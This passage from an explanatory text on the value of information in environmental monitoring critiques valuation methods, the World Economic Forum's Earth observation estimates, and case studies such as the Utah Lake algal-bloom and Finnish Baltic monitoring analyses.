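Mistaken closures also count, because closing a safe lake costs €16,000 and prevents no harm. If half of the images that appeared to show a bloom were wrong, acting on them would lose an average of €1,000 per closure. The regulator would do better to wait for the samples, so the images would have no value for this decision.

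### Putting a price on outcomes

Lost crops, damaged buildings and missed working days have market prices, so they are the easiest outcomes to value. The European Commission's *The costs of not implementing EU environmental law* (2019), for example, values the harm from poor bathing water at €53 million to €309 million a year, based on the labour productivity lost to stomach illness. This estimate leaves out discomfort and spoiled holidays. IW:LEARN, a network for people who manage international waters, warns that subsidies can distort market prices and that most of the benefits people get from ecosystems are not traded. One business's loss may also be another's gain, as when a flood closes a café and some of its customers go to one on higher ground.

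Analysts value prevented deaths using the *value of a statistical life* (VSL), which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay €50 to lower that risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay €5 million to prevent one expected death. At that VSL, an air-quality alert that lowered the risk by 1 in a million for two million people would be worth €10 million, before subtracting the cost of staying indoors.

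Avoided deaths typically make up most of the quantified benefits of air pollution rules, according to Roman, Hammitt and Walsh in *Expert Elicitation of VSL*. An air monitor's estimated value can therefore depend heavily on the monetary value assigned to each avoided death, known as the value of a statistical life (VSL). In a pilot study, they asked experts how uncertain the VSL is, first for deaths in accidents and then for deaths from air pollution, whose victims may differ in age, income and health. For greenhouse gases, the corresponding value is the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the damage done by emitting one more tonne.

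A clean river has no market price, but people reveal something about its value when they spend money to reach it or pay more for a house beside it. Economists call the first approach the travel cost method and the second hedonic pricing. They can also ask people directly what they would pay (contingent valuation) or have them choose between packages of environmental improvements and costs (choice experiments). Pannell (2012) points out in *Valuing environmental intangibles, part 2* that the first two methods have the advantage of resting on real behaviour, while surveys can also capture *existence value*, which is what people would pay to know that something survives even if they never visit it.

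Survey respondents may know very little about what they are valuing, and they are not spending real money. Pannell's blog, Pannell Discussions, acknowledges that the results sometimes look implausible but argues that they are probably better than some of the other information used in the same analysis. That is a fair reason to use a survey, but its result should still be reported with a range.

A new survey for every project would cost too much, so analysts often borrow a value from an existing study, a method called *benefit transfer*. To put a price on drinking water purified from polluted rivers and lakes, the European Commission used a study of how much more Danes would pay for naturally clean groundwater than for purified water. It applied that figure to 19.4 million households across the EU, for a total of about €372 million a year. The transfer changed both the country and the source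 of the water. The Commission warned that Danes are unusually proud of their groundwater, so the price may be too high for other countries.

### Where the Weser's €200 million came from

Luhede and colleagues also took their value for a river in a good ecological state from an existing estimate. The European Commission had estimated that Germany forgoes €820 million to €3,304 million a year because many of its waters are not in that state. Scaled to the area of the Weser basin, this is roughly €115 million to €450 million, and the study's main analysis used €200 million.

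The German figure was itself transferred from estimates of willingness to pay in particular river basins. The Commission had used those estimates in an earlier study and now adjusted them for inflation and for price levels in each country. It assumed that the benefit is proportional to the area of water below good status and that coastal water is worth as much as rivers and lakes. It acknowledged that a proper assessment would have to examine each basin separately, which was beyond its scope.

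The high estimate is about four times the low one in almost every country, so the range seems to reflect the difference between the basins where the values originated rather than anything particular to Germany. Scaling by area also assumes that a thinly populated basin has the same value per square kilometre as a crowded one, even though it has fewer people to pay.

Borrowed numbers can also contain mistakes. The Commission's table gives Ireland a forgone benefit of €378 million to €1,524 million, close to the United Kingdom's figure, although Ireland had reported no data. It lists Italy, which had reported data, as unavailable. The two rows were probably swapped, which would make the Irish figure Italy's. A new Weser study should in any case start from the European Commission's *Update of the costs of not implementing EU environmental law* (2025), which uses later data.

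How much the price matters depends on what the data would change. The table gives values in millions of euros a year. The two middle columns use the study's prior probability of 0.1 that a river is good, and the last column uses 0.6.

| Value of a good river | Payoff from restoring | EVPI, prior 0.1 | 95 per cent test, prior 0.1 | EVPI, prior 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 25 | 9 | 7.4 | 10 |
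| 200 | 110 | 9 | 3.6 | 44 |
| 450 | 360 | 9 | 0 | 54 |

With a prior of 0.1, perfect information saves only the cost of needless work, which the agency can look up in its budget. The same is true with a prior of 0.6 if a good river is worth €450 million. But if it is worth €115 million or €200 million, the manager does nothing by default, so the gain comes from restoring bad rivers and depends directly on the borrowed price of a good river.

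An analyst can often avoid the hardest pricing problem by checking which way the data would change the decision. This works less well for real instruments, because the cost of their mistakes also depends on that price.

### When a better price is worth paying for

An agency that doubts a borrowed value can commission a better one. In *The value of a value*, Pannell, Johnston and colleagues (2025) used value of information analysis to work out when an agency should do this, taking a decision about improving water quality as their example. The agency can run a survey or study people's actual behaviour, following best practice more or less closely, or it can borrow a value. Pannell and colleagues used experts' estimates of each method's accuracy to model the expected improvement in the decision, which they compared with the cost of the study.

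The net benefit varied widely with the size of the project, how much the agency already knew, the method's accuracy and cost, and whether the benefits came from using the water or merely from knowing it was clean. Pannell and colleagues concluded that the familiar generalisations about such studies may be too simple.

The Weser example shows why. With a prior of 0.1, restoring the river is the best default whenever a good river is worth more than €100 million a year. The whole range from €115 million to €450 million lies above that, so a better valuation within it could not change the default. It could change whether the manager follows the 95 per cent test, which is worth following only if a good river is worth less than €280 million. If the true value is equally likely to be €115 million or €450 million, the average is €282.5 million, so a manager who doesn't know the true value would ignore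 the test. A manager who learned that the value was €115 million would follow the test and save €7.4 million a year. Because there is a 50 per cent chance of this, a perfect valuation would be worth €3.7 million a year, but only to a manager who had the test.

Valuation studies seldom report having informed a real decision. In *The value of a non-market value*, Pannell accepts that an unused result has no value by this definition. But he says ignoring a result is not necessarily a problem, because many would not have changed the decision. He adds that efforts to get agencies to use valuations should focus on cases where the potential value is high.

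### Gains that arrive later

An agency usually pays for an instrument before anyone benefits from it. *Discounting* converts future gains into an equivalent sum today. At a yearly discount rate *r*, a gain of *B* after *t* years has a present value of:

*B* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

Suppose the 95 per cent test could run for 20 years and save €3.6 million at the end of each year. Those savings are worth €53.6 million today at a discount rate of 3 per cent, but €38.1 million at 7 per cent. An agency offered the whole system for €45 million would therefore buy it only if it used the lower rate.

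The choice of discount rate matters more when savings are delayed. If the same 20 years of savings started ten years later, because analysts needed a long record before they could use the readings, the present value would fall to €39.9 million at 3 per cent and €19.4 million at 7 per cent.

Economists don't agree on which discount rate to use. Some base it on what the money could earn elsewhere, and others on how much weight society should give to people in the future, which usually leads to a lower rate. An analyst should therefore report results for several rates. The rate should include inflation only if the benefits do. If the probabilities already include the risk that the instrument fails, raising the rate to allow for it counts that risk twice.

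### What a risk-averse buyer would pay

Poh and Horvitz (1996), in *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value*, define the value of perfect information as the highest price ρ the decision maker would pay for it. If *u* is the utility of a payoff, ρ solves:

E[max over actions of *u*(payoff − ρ)] = max over actions of E[*u*(payoff)]

The price is inside the utility function because the buyer pays it whatever the information turns out to be. Unless the buyer is risk-neutral, ρ generally differs from the gain in expected utility from the information.

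A grower can sell a crop today for €100,000 or wait. Waiting brings in €196,000 if the weather stays dry and nothing if it hails, and the two are equally likely. The grower's utility is the square root of income in thousands of euros. Selling now has a utility of 10, while waiting has an average utility of 7, so without a forecast the grower sells now.

A free perfect forecast would raise the grower's average utility from 10 to (14 + 10)/2 = 12. To express this gain in money, the analyst finds the payment that would bring the average back down to 10. That payment is €42,240, which would leave the grower with €153,760 in a dry year (a utility of 12.4) or €57,760 in a year with hail (7.6). A risk-neutral grower would pay up to €48,000.

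A gamble's *certain equivalent* is the guaranteed sum that the grower would like just as much. It is €144,000 with the free forecast and €100,000 without it. The difference, €44,000, is still too high a value for the forecast, because paying for it makes the grower poorer and so more sensitive to risk. Subtracting certain equivalents is exact only for people with what Poh and Horvitz call the *delta property*, meaning that adding the same sum to every outcome raises their certain equivalent by exactly that sum.

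A government can often ignore risk aversion. Suppose a project is equally likely to gain or lose €100 million, shared equally among ten million taxpayers who each have €30,000 and the same attitude to risk as the grower. Each gains or loses €10 and would pay less than a tenth of a cent to avoid the gamble, so all ten million together would pay about €8,000. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind made the general argument in 1970 that the total cost of bearing a risk shrinks towards zero as more people share it, provided the risk is unrelated to their other income.

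The argument fails when the people who suffer a loss have to bear it themselves. A flood that destroys a town costs its residents far more than €10 each, and only full compensation would spread the loss over all taxpayers. The argument also fails for losses that come when everyone is already worse off, such as a drought in a country that depends mainly on farming. In such cases a warning can be worth more than the average losses it prevents, and the analyst should value it from the point of view of the people at risk.

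### Adding up across users

Multiplying an average user's gain by the number of people who use public data can give a very wrong total. In the frost example from the cost–loss model, frost occurs on one night in ten, and the warnings have a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.1. Suppose 1,000 growers each have €1,000 at stake. Some do not receive the warnings, and others receive them but have no heaters or sprinklers to protect their crops.

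| Cost–loss ratio | Growers | Possible saving per grower per night | Share who can receive and act on warnings | Total saving per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 200 | €0 | 90% | €0 |
| 0.05 | 300 | €21.50 | 90% | €5,805 |
| 0.1 | 200 | €63 | 50% | €6,300 |
| 0.2 | 200 | €46 | 20% | €1,840 |
| 0.5 | 100 | €0 | 20% | €0 |

The warnings save the 1,000 growers €13,945 a night in total. A grower with the average cost–loss ratio of 0.129 would save €58 a night, so an analyst who treated every grower as average would report about €58,000. Allowing for the differences in cost–loss ratio roughly halves that figure, because the warnings are useless to 300 of the growers and worth little to another 300. The figure halves again because many growers cannot receive the warnings or respond to them.

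These differences persist even when data are free. *From Licensing to Open Access* (Pidduck, Modigliani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts released its whole catalogue of forecasts under an open licence in October 2025. The centre produces more than 400 terabytes a day, too much to deliver free to everyone, so the free service offers a smaller selection, including ready-made charts for people who cannot program and raw files for those who can. Organisations that need tailored delivery and round-the-clock support pay for them. More than 93 per cent of the organisations that had paid before the change still had a service agreement six months later, so they evidently value reliable delivery as well as the data.

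Another common error is counting the same gain at several points in the chain. Suppose an agency sells satellite data for €10 million to a firm, which spends €15 million on staff and computers and sells forecasts to farmers for €30 million. The forecasts save the farmers €50 million worth of crops. Adding the agency's revenue, the firm's revenue and the farmers' savings gives €90 million, but the only benefit is the €50 million of saved crops, and producing the forecasts used €15 million of labour and equipment. The net gain is €35 million, before subtracting the cost of the satellite. An analyst can reach the same figure by adding what each party keeps: €20 million for the farmers, €5 million for the firm and €10 million for the agency.

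For the same reason, licence fees are a poor measure of the value of open data. The European weather centre had collected about €135 million in fees over the years. Abolishing them moved money from the centre to its users, which is not in itself a gain to society. Society gains from new users whom the fees had kept out, and from no longer having to enforce the rules against passing data on.

Benefits can overlap even when they involve no payments. The European Commission estimated that badly treated sewage causes €2.1 billion to €4.2 billion of damage a year, but left this out of its total because the value of good ecological status already included it.

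### Taking a headline total apart

Public debate about monitoring often relies on much larger numbers. The World Economic Forum's *Amplifying the Global Value of Earth Observation* (2024), produced with the consultancy Deloitte, puts the potential value of Earth observation, mainly from satellites, at $266 billion in 2023 and $703 billion in 2030. The total for the whole period is $3.8 trillion. For each use, the calculation is:

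value = size of the industry × share of it that could use the data × percentage benefit × adoption rate

The percentages come from published studies of particular uses, whose results the World Economic Forum extended to the whole world. For instance, precision farming adds 4.5 per cent to the maize crop, and satellite data cut wildfire losses by 16 per cent. Some of these studies may be sound, but the formula leaves out what users spend on equipment and staff to act on the data.

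The adoption rates are based on 51 survey replies covering 14 industries, or fewer than four per industry on average. Twenty-one replies came from the Earth observation industry and 16 from commercial users of its data. Six specialists from the Earth observation industry then helped refine the results. The survey has no separate group for firms that considered satellite data and decided against it, although they would know most about why adoption is slow.

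The rise in adoption from 39 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in 2030 would alone increase the value by a factor of 1.85, but the reported value rises by a factor of 2.64. Most of the difference probably comes from industry growth, which is measured in nominal dollars and so includes inflation. The World Economic Forum's method keeps the percentage benefits fixed, so existing users gain more only because their industries grow. The $119 billion of the increase attributed to these users is therefore not evidence, as the Forum claims, that they will go on finding value in the data. The $3.8 trillion total also appears to be an undiscounted sum over eight years, since it is close to eight times the average of the first and last years.

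In the same analysis, each additional percentage point of adoption adds $9.8 billion a year, which is $703 billion divided by 72. That would be right only if the next firm to adopt gained as much as the average firm that already had. Firms with the most to gain usually adopt first, so the true figure is probably lower.

Some of the gains are transfers. The World Economic Forum counts the premiums that producers can charge for goods with a verified origin, such as $70 a tonne for cocoa and 30 per cent for lithium, but buyers pay those premiums. Buyers presumably get some assurance in return, though the premium would shrink if every producer could offer the same assurance. The analysis also includes a 5.24 per cent increase in investors' returns from better market information. Some of that increase must come from the investors on the other side of the trade.

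Adding the Earth observation industry's value to its customers' gains also risks double counting, as in the example of the farmers. This matters less here because the World Economic Forum estimates that analyzing and using the data creates around 150 times as much value as collecting it.

The valuation of weather forecasts is the simplest case of multiplying a sector's output by a percentage. In this calculation, forecasts add 0.14 per cent to the output of mining, 0.12 per cent to health, 0.08 per cent to manufacturing and 0.02 per cent to supply chains. For a sector with an output of $1 trillion, 0.08 per cent is $800 million, and halving the percentage lowers the estimate by $400 million. The calculation does not identify any decision that a forecast would change. A decision-based estimate for mining would have to start with a decision, such as whether a site manager stops work before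 a storm. It would need the cost of stopping, the damage from carrying on and the number of storms the manager would otherwise have missed.

The adoption rates make this estimate stranger. The World Economic Forum expects the share of the insurance industry using Earth observation to rise from 28 to 88 per cent. Applying these rates to weather forecasts would more than triple the forecasts' value to insurers in seven years, even though insurers already have access to them.

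The World Economic Forum's $703 billion total includes lives saved after earthquakes, priced with the value of a statistical life, and buildings saved from fire. GDP includes neither, and would count rebuilding a burnt house as output. The Forum's comparison of its total with the GDP of Belgium is therefore not like for like.

A separate estimate, that Earth observation could help avoid two billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions a year, does not account for whether anyone acts on the information. About 84 per cent of the total is methane from oil and gas operations, assuming that 70 per cent of these emissions are preventable. A satellite can find a leak, but somebody has to repair it. The World Economic Forum itself cites an estimate that companies could eliminate almost 45 per cent of these emissions at no net cost, which suggests that many companies need more than a satellite image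 to act.

### Case studies and the uses they miss

The Sentinel Benefits Study, a European project, works in the opposite direction. The Sentinels are the satellites of the EU's Copernicus programme, and their data are free. In each case, the analysts follow one product made from the data, from the firm that makes it to the organisation that uses it, the people that organisation serves, and the wider public. They interview users to find out what they do differently because of the product. In the Baltic, for example, ice maps help ships reach remote towns in winter, and in Norway, maps of ground movement help regulators oversee construction.

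This makes it possible to check every link in the chain, but the cases are not typical. The analysts accept only products in regular use and need a user willing to spend time on the study and share sensitive information. Firms may also see a good case as marketing. At one point, the project had completed 15 full cases and eight short ones out of 250 candidates. Products that users tried and abandoned had little chance of being chosen, so multiplying the average value of a case by the number of users would overstate the total.

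The later links are also weaker than the first. A road agency can say how it used a map of ground movement, but drivers who lose less time to repairs do not know that a satellite was involved. The analysts sometimes extend a local result to a whole country, as they did from groundwater in the Spanish region of Murcia to the rest of Spain, which is another use of benefit transfer. They also use judgement to score environmental, social and other benefits from 0 to 5. These scores are useful for describing benefits that have no price, but they should not be added to the monetary estimates, especially as some benefits, such as the leisure of Swedish forest owners, appear in both.

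Defenders of headline totals reply that case studies will never cover most users. The European Space Agency's article *The socio-economic value of satellite Earth observations* (2021) reports that almost 400,000 people had registered for Sentinel data and downloaded more than 300 petabytes. In it, Alessandra Tassa, who works on Copernicus at the agency, says that relatively little is known about what they do with the data. Adding up two dozen cases would implicitly value everyone else's use at zero, which is certainly wrong. The World Economic Forum's total is also incomplete, because it excludes defence, effects that spread through the wider economy, and uses such as tracking locusts and managing refugee settlements.

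This is a good argument that the sum of the known cases is too low, but it does not support any particular total, because a percentage of an industry's output contains no more information about the unseen users than the case studies do. Tassa herself recommends following the data to the people who benefit. Even a correct total would not settle most budget decisions, because it compares all Earth observation with none, while an agency usually has to decide about one more satellite.

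A random sample of registered users would help with both problems. It would include people who downloaded an image once and never opened it, and people who use the data in ways no analyst had thought of. Interviewers could ask each person which decision the data had changed. The survey of Landsat users came close to this, but it missed people who use products others made from the images. To find them, interviewers would have to ask each user to name the people who receive their work, then follow up with a random selection of those recipients.

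## What would have been decided without the monitoring

Asking people which decision the data changed is harder than it sounds, because the answer depends on something that never happened. An analyst has to make three separate assumptions:

- what the decision maker would know without the system, from other sources and from existing records
- what they would do on that knowledge
- what they will actually do with the new data

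Suppose a town floods once a year, and each flood costs €1 million if the town is unprepared. With a day's warning, people can move their belongings and put up barriers, which cuts the cost to €400,000, including these preparations. A proposed gauge would give this warning before every flood, with no false alarms. If the town has no other warnings, and prepares whenever it is warned and never otherwise, the gauge is worth €600,000 a year. Each later row of the table changes one of these assumptions. The figures are in thousands of euros a year.

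| Assumption changed | Cost without the gauge | Cost with the gauge | Value of the gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| An older gauge upstream already warns of half the floods | 700 | 400 | 300 |
| Without warnings, the town would leave barriers up all year | 550 | 400 | 150 |
| The town acts on only 60 per cent of the new warnings | 1,000 | 640 | 360 |

The assumptions also interact. If the town now leaves its barriers up all year, but takes them down once it has the gauge and then acts on only 60 per cent of the warnings, its costs rise from €550,000 to €640,000.

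Existing records matter most when an agency is thinking of closing a monitoring system. If it switches off a river gauge after 30 years, a dam operator can still use the old readings, though they become a poorer guide as the river changes. The loss in the first year may therefore be small even if the gauge was well worth installing.

The opposite mistake is to treat a low EVPI as a reason to end monitoring. *Value of information in natural resource management*, a study of pink-footed geese, found that perfect information would add little to the management of the birds. That calculation compares perfect knowledge with what managers know while monitoring continues, so although it can show that extra monitoring is not worthwhile, it does not test whether the managers would do as well with none.

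### The VALUABLES framework

Resources for the Future's *Value of Science 106* sets out the framework of the VALUABLES Consortium, the organization's joint project with NASA. The framework is a grid with three rows (information, decisions and outcomes) and two columns, one with the improved data and one without. The value of the data is the difference between the two outcomes. The table fills in the grid for two of the consortium's studies.

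| | Algal blooms, with satellite data | Algal blooms, without | Blue whales, with satellite data | Blue whales, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case | Reference | Counterfactual | Counterfactual | Reference |
| Information | Weekly images, monthly tests, visitors' reports | Monthly tests, visitors' reports | Near-real-time predictions of where whales are | Sightings from survey ships |
| Decision | Consider warning swimmers every week | Consider it every month, or after a report | Slow ships down in fewer places, less often | Slow ships down more widely |
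| Outcome | Fewer illnesses | More illnesses | Cheaper protection of whales | Costlier protection |

The reference case is the world as it is, and the counterfactual is the hypothetical alternative. Lake managers in Utah were already using satellite images, so the counterfactual is managing the lake without them. Nobody was yet using the whale predictions to set speed limits for ships, so in that case the counterfactual is a world where the predictions are used. Other analysts define "counterfactual" differently. According to *Causal Networks to Inform Decisions for Ecological Restoration*, it is typically the decision made with the next-best information, whether or not the data are already in use.

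The assumption that needs the most scrutiny depends on whether the monitoring system is already in use. If it is, an analyst can observe what people do with the data but has to guess what they would do without them. When a system is only proposed, present decisions are observable, and the analyst has to guess whether anyone will use the new data. In the whale study, even the regulation was hypothetical, and the estimated value ranged from $21 million to $332 million a year depending on how much protection the assumed rule required.

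*Value of Science 107* (Kuwayama and Aldy, 2021) advises filling in the first row by asking users what their second-best source is, or what they relied on before the data arrived.

### From a satellite image to a benefit at Utah Lake

The algal-bloom study is the clearest example of the framework because it quantifies every step. *Quantifying the Human Health Benefits of Using Satellite Information* (Stroming, Robertson and colleagues, 2020) examines a bloom on Utah Lake, a shallow lake popular with swimmers and boaters. On 12 June 2017 the state's monthly test found no cyanobacteria, the organisms that make such blooms toxic. Eight days later a satellite image showed a bloom in Provo Bay, on the eastern shore. Laboratory tests confirmed toxins, and officials posted warnings.

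Stroming and colleagues assumed that, without the image, complaints from sick swimmers would have revealed the bloom before the next monthly test, which was about three weeks away. They assumed the warnings would have gone up seven days later than they did, because symptoms in an Australian study appeared two to seven days after contact with a bloom.

About 10,000 people a week visit the state park on the lake in June, and surveys suggested that about 40 per cent of them go into the water. Stroming and colleagues estimated use of the other access points by counting Google reviews, assuming that a place with twice the reviews has twice the visitors. After they left out two places far from the bloom, their estimate was 8,000 people exposed in a week. Earlier research in Australia and Florida suggested that 5 per cent of them, or 400 people, would have had stomach symptoms.

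| Severity | People | Cost per case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 200 | $11 | $2,000 |
| Moderate | 170 | $264 | $45,000 |
| Severe | 30 | $10,719 | $322,000 |

The total is about $370,000, and the 30 severe cases make up 87 per cent of it. The number of severe cases seems to come from a record of earlier outbreaks, in which 3 per cent of patients went into hospital and another 12 per cent visited some kind of emergency department. However, every severe case is costed as a hospital stay. If only the 3 per cent had cost that much and the other 12 per cent had been counted as moderate cases, the total would have been about $118,000.

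The assumed seven-day delay matters as much. With a two-day delay, the benefit falls to $106,000, and if the bloom had gone undetected until the next test, the benefit would have been $1,057,000. Resources for the Future's *Video Explainer* describes an even simpler counterfactual, in which officials without the satellite data never close the lake. That version would credit the satellite with preventing illnesses that complaints from the first patients would have prevented anyway.

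Stroming and colleagues changed one assumption at a time and report a benefit of between $55,000 and $1,057,000. Changing two at once widens that range, since the benefit is only $16,000 with a two-day delay and no severe cases.

The case *with* the satellite is also idealised. It assumes no delay, exposure or illness, although somebody had to take samples, wait for the laboratory and put up signs. In 2016, officials had needed about three days to post warnings around the whole lake. If they needed three days in 2017 as well, the satellite gained four days instead of seven, and the benefit falls to $211,000. The study also assumes that every visitor obeys the signs. The benefit is proportional to compliance, so if only half of them obeyed, the $211,000 would fall by half.

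Stroming and colleagues believe that the factors they left out would raise the estimate overall. Counting breathing problems and poisoned dogs would raise it, but counting incomplete compliance and the loss to people who gave up a swim would lower it, and they give no figures to show which effect is larger.

The counterfactual can also change after a study is finished. By 2019, managers had put up permanent signs telling visitors not to swim if they saw a bloom. An image like the one from June 2017 would now be worth less, because some swimmers would stay out of the water even without it.

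### "No monitoring" in the Baltic

At Utah Lake the comparison was with a real alternative. Nygård and colleagues (2016), in *Price vs. Value of Marine Monitoring*, instead compared Finland's marine monitoring with complete ignorance. EU law requires member states to aim for good environmental status in their seas. The study supposes that the sea is in a poor, moderate or good state and that the government chooses between doing nothing, an intermediate programme costing €136 million and a strict one costing €500 million. The study's figures imply these payoffs, in millions of euros:

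| | Sea poor | Sea moderate | Sea good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 894 | 2,090 |
| Intermediate programme | 758 | 1,652 | 1,954 |
| Strict programme | 1,288 | 1,590 | 1,590 |

Nygård and colleagues define "no monitoring" as treating the three states as equally likely, and "good monitoring" as identifying the true state 80 per cent of the time. They conclude that moving from no monitoring to good monitoring is worth €50 million to €151 million, and that the value of monitoring is an order of magnitude greater than its cost, which is €5.9 million a year for marine biodiversity.

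The published range comes from subtracting the value of perfect information with good monitoring from its value without monitoring. Perfect information is worth €185 million to a government with no monitoring, and €34 million, €67 million or €135 million to one with good monitoring, depending on the true state. This method treats the instrument's error rates as if they were posterior probabilities. Applying Bayes' rule to the same payoffs and error rates gives a single value of €98 million, which is well inside the published range, and the problems with the assumptions are larger than this error.

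The value of the monitoring and its cost should be compared over the same period. *Cost-Effective Marine Protection* (Oinonen, Hyytiäinen and colleagues, 2016), the source of the €136 million, estimated the cost of the programme over a six-year cycle. The government chooses a programme once per cycle, so the value should be compared with the cost of six years of monitoring, about €35 million. This makes the value a little under three times the cost, rather than ten times or more. The benefits are single sums for reaching a given state, and it is unclear how many years they cover. If they are yearly, the payoffs subtract six years of costs from one year of benefits.

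The accuracies are invented, and Nygård and colleagues acknowledge that they are illustrative. They affect the value of monitoring, but less than one might expect. If monitoring were right 70 per cent of the time, with its errors split in the same proportions, it would be worth €77 million. If it were right 50 per cent of the time, as in the study's own figures for weak monitoring, it would be worth €30 million, which no longer covers six years of costs.

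The prior matters more. A prior of equal chances depends on how many categories the analyst chose. With two categories, good and not good, the same reasoning would give the sea a 50 per cent chance of being good instead of 33 per cent. Finnish officials also knew more than equal chances imply. Oinonen and colleagues report that scientists and officials had already concluded that the sea fell short on five of the 11 aspects of good status, including biodiversity, food webs and eutrophication, the three from which the study derives its €2,090 million. The table keeps the study's payoffs and its 80 per cent accuracy and changes only the prior. Values are in millions of euros per cycle.

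| Chance that the sea is poor / moderate / good | EVPI | Value of good monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 187 | 98 |
| 20% / 70% / 10% | 93 | 52 |
| 20% / 80% / 0% | 49 | 24 |
| 50% / 50% / 0% | 31 | 0 |

The second row uses the probabilities from the study's introductory example. In the last row, the strict programme is best after every reading, so the monitoring cannot change the decision. Once officials have ruled out a good state, the monitoring is worth at most €39 million, however the remaining probability is divided.

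The equal-chances baseline does not help a government decide whether to pay for the next six years of monitoring, since the government will still have the earlier results. It is a fair way to value the programme's whole history, on the argument that officials knew the sea fell short only because Finland had monitored it. Even that valuation should allow for what fishermen, swimmers and neighbouring countries would have noticed without the monitoring.

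The zero in the last row also depends on an oddity in the payoffs. The study predicts that both programmes would turn a poor sea into a moderate one, but it values that result at €894 million under the intermediate programme and €1,788 million under the strict one. If the sea is already moderate, it predicts that the intermediate programme would keep it moderate and values that result at €1,788 million. If a moderate sea were always worth €894 million, monitoring would be worth €104 million in the last row instead of nothing. The Finnish figures therefore can't establish either that monitoring is worthless or that it returns ten times its cost.

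The counterfactual also applies to costs. Of the €5.9 million a year, €2.2 million pays for fish data that serve the EU's fisheries policy and would presumably be collected anyway. That leaves an avoidable cost of €3.7 million a year, or €22 million per cycle. Nygård and colleagues similarly left out the cost of some seal survey flights because the border guard would have flown them in any case.

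### Ideal and observed decision makers

The Finnish study also assumes that the government picks the programme with the highest expected net benefit. Given the study's payoffs, a government that had ruled out that the sea was in a good state should choose the strict programme unless it was about 90 per cent sure that the state was moderate. But Finland planned the intermediate programme. Working groups had drawn up the candidate measures and screened them for technical feasibility and social acceptability before the economists began.

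If the strict programme was never a serious possibility, the monitoring loses its value even with equal chances. The government would then do nothing only if it was at least 84.8 per cent sure that the sea was in good condition, and after a reading of "good" it would be only 84.2 per cent sure. The margin is narrow, but it shows that the entire €98 million was money saved by not carrying out a €500 million programme that the government was not planning.

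The law can require an action regardless of the data. Ohio puts general warning signs at every recreational lake that has had a bloom before, so a new satellite image cannot change that decision. Other rules guarantee that data will have an effect, such as Ohio's requirement for stronger warnings when toxins pass set concentrations. Satellites can detect the algae but not the toxins, so under that rule an image can only make officials take a sample sooner. *Decision-grade digital twins for in situ bioremediation of contaminated soil and groundwater* similarly argues that frequent measurements during the cleanup of polluted ground are worth the effort only if the operator has something to adjust and has decided beforehand what reading would justify adjusting it.

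Agencies may also ignore data that they are free to use. Health economists have a method for distinguishing this problem from a lack of information. *What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations*, a review of their work, traces the method to Fenwick and colleagues, who compared four situations in which information and its use were each either perfect or at current levels. The same comparison can be made for the town whose older upstream gauge warns of half the floods. The costs are in thousands of euros a year.

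| | Town acts on 60 per cent of warnings | Town acts on every warning |
|---|---|---|
| Older gauge only | 820 | 700 |
| New gauge | 640 | 400 |

The new gauge would save €180,000 a year if the town responds to warnings as it does now. Acting on every warning from the older gauge alone would save €120,000 a year and might need only a flood drill. Doing both would save €420,000 a year, rather than the €300,000 expected from adding the two, because the new gauge's extra warnings save more when the town acts on all of them.

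*Subcategorizing the Expected Value of Perfect Implementation* (Johannesen, Janzon and colleagues, 2020) divides the loss from imperfect use of medical treatments into slow, low and delayed uptake. The distinction is useful for monitoring because the remedies differ. If a new gauge would otherwise lie unused for three years while the town rewrites its emergency plan, the town could start the rewrite before the gauge arrives. If half the residents never respond, an earlier start won't help.

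An estimate based only on what people do today can also be too low, because some actions become possible only once the data exist. For example, insurers need rainfall measurements to sell farmers insurance that pays out when measured rainfall is low. But analysts should not attribute the whole benefit of a new policy to the data if a cruder version was possible without them. The whale study handles this well by assuming speed limits both with and without the data and comparing how precisely regulators could apply them.

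An estimate that assumes an ideal decision maker shows what the data could achieve, so a good instrument isn't undervalued because of fixable bad management. It also avoids assuming that present officials' habits will last for a satellite's 15-year life. An estimate based on observed behaviour shows what taxpayers are likely to get for their money. For a decision about this year's budget, the observed baseline seems the better main estimate, with the ideal one beside it to show how much value could be gained by using the data better.

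An analysis should not compare a decision maker's observed behavior without the data to ideal behavior with them, because this credits the instrument with the improvement in management. The Weser manager who ignored existing evidence and then acted perfectly on a new survey was an example. The Utah Lake study tends toward the same problem, because it assumes a realistic delay without the satellite but instant warnings and full compliance when the satellite is available. Studies of climate monitoring can also do this when they assume that policy changes as soon as a trend is confirmed.

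### Evidence for the baseline

Interviews are the usual way to find out what people would have done. Kuwayama and Aldy (2021), in *Value of Science 108*, suggest starting with informal conversations and then checking the answers against manuals, regulations and guidance documents. These documents are a useful check because they were written before anyone asked what the data were worth.

An estimate of what monitoring is worth can depend on a single answer from the people who used it. In *Value of Science 202*, Kuwayama (2022) describes how Cleary and colleagues valued two online flood maps that helped a Mississippi county plan the relocation of two wastewater plants. Officials said having the maps early saved one to two years of planning. Cleary and colleagues calculated from this that the maps avoided $1.1 million to $2.2 million in expected storm damage. If the officials had said three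 months, the estimate would have been about $280,000.

Officials have reasons to slant their answers. Kuwayama notes that taking part in a study is not normally their job, and that the study may reveal they could have made a better decision. People who receive data free also have an interest in calling the data indispensable. Answers about particular events are harder to slant than general ones, so "What did you do the last time the images were late?" is a better question than "How important are the images?"

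Analysts can instead survey users and let them judge what they would do without the monitoring. Kuwayama describes a survey that asked Landsat users whether they would pay a given price for an equivalent image, out of their existing budget, if Landsat were no longer available. Combined with the number of downloads, their answers implied a benefit of $3.45 billion in 2017. With this method, the analyst does not have to trace each decision but cannot check whether users had thought about their alternatives.

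Past decisions are better evidence where they exist. Utah Lake had a bloom in July 2016, the year before managers began using the satellite images. On 15 July, before officials had posted an advisory, 225 people called the poison control centre about the bloom, and nearly 300 more called over the following weeks. In 2017 the centre had no reports in the first weeks of the bloom and only 18 in all of June. This supports the claim that earlier warnings helped, but it compares only two blooms, which may have differed in size and toxicity. People who remembered 2016 may also have recognised the next bloom sooner. Comparing many places with and without the data would give firmer estimates of how people respond.

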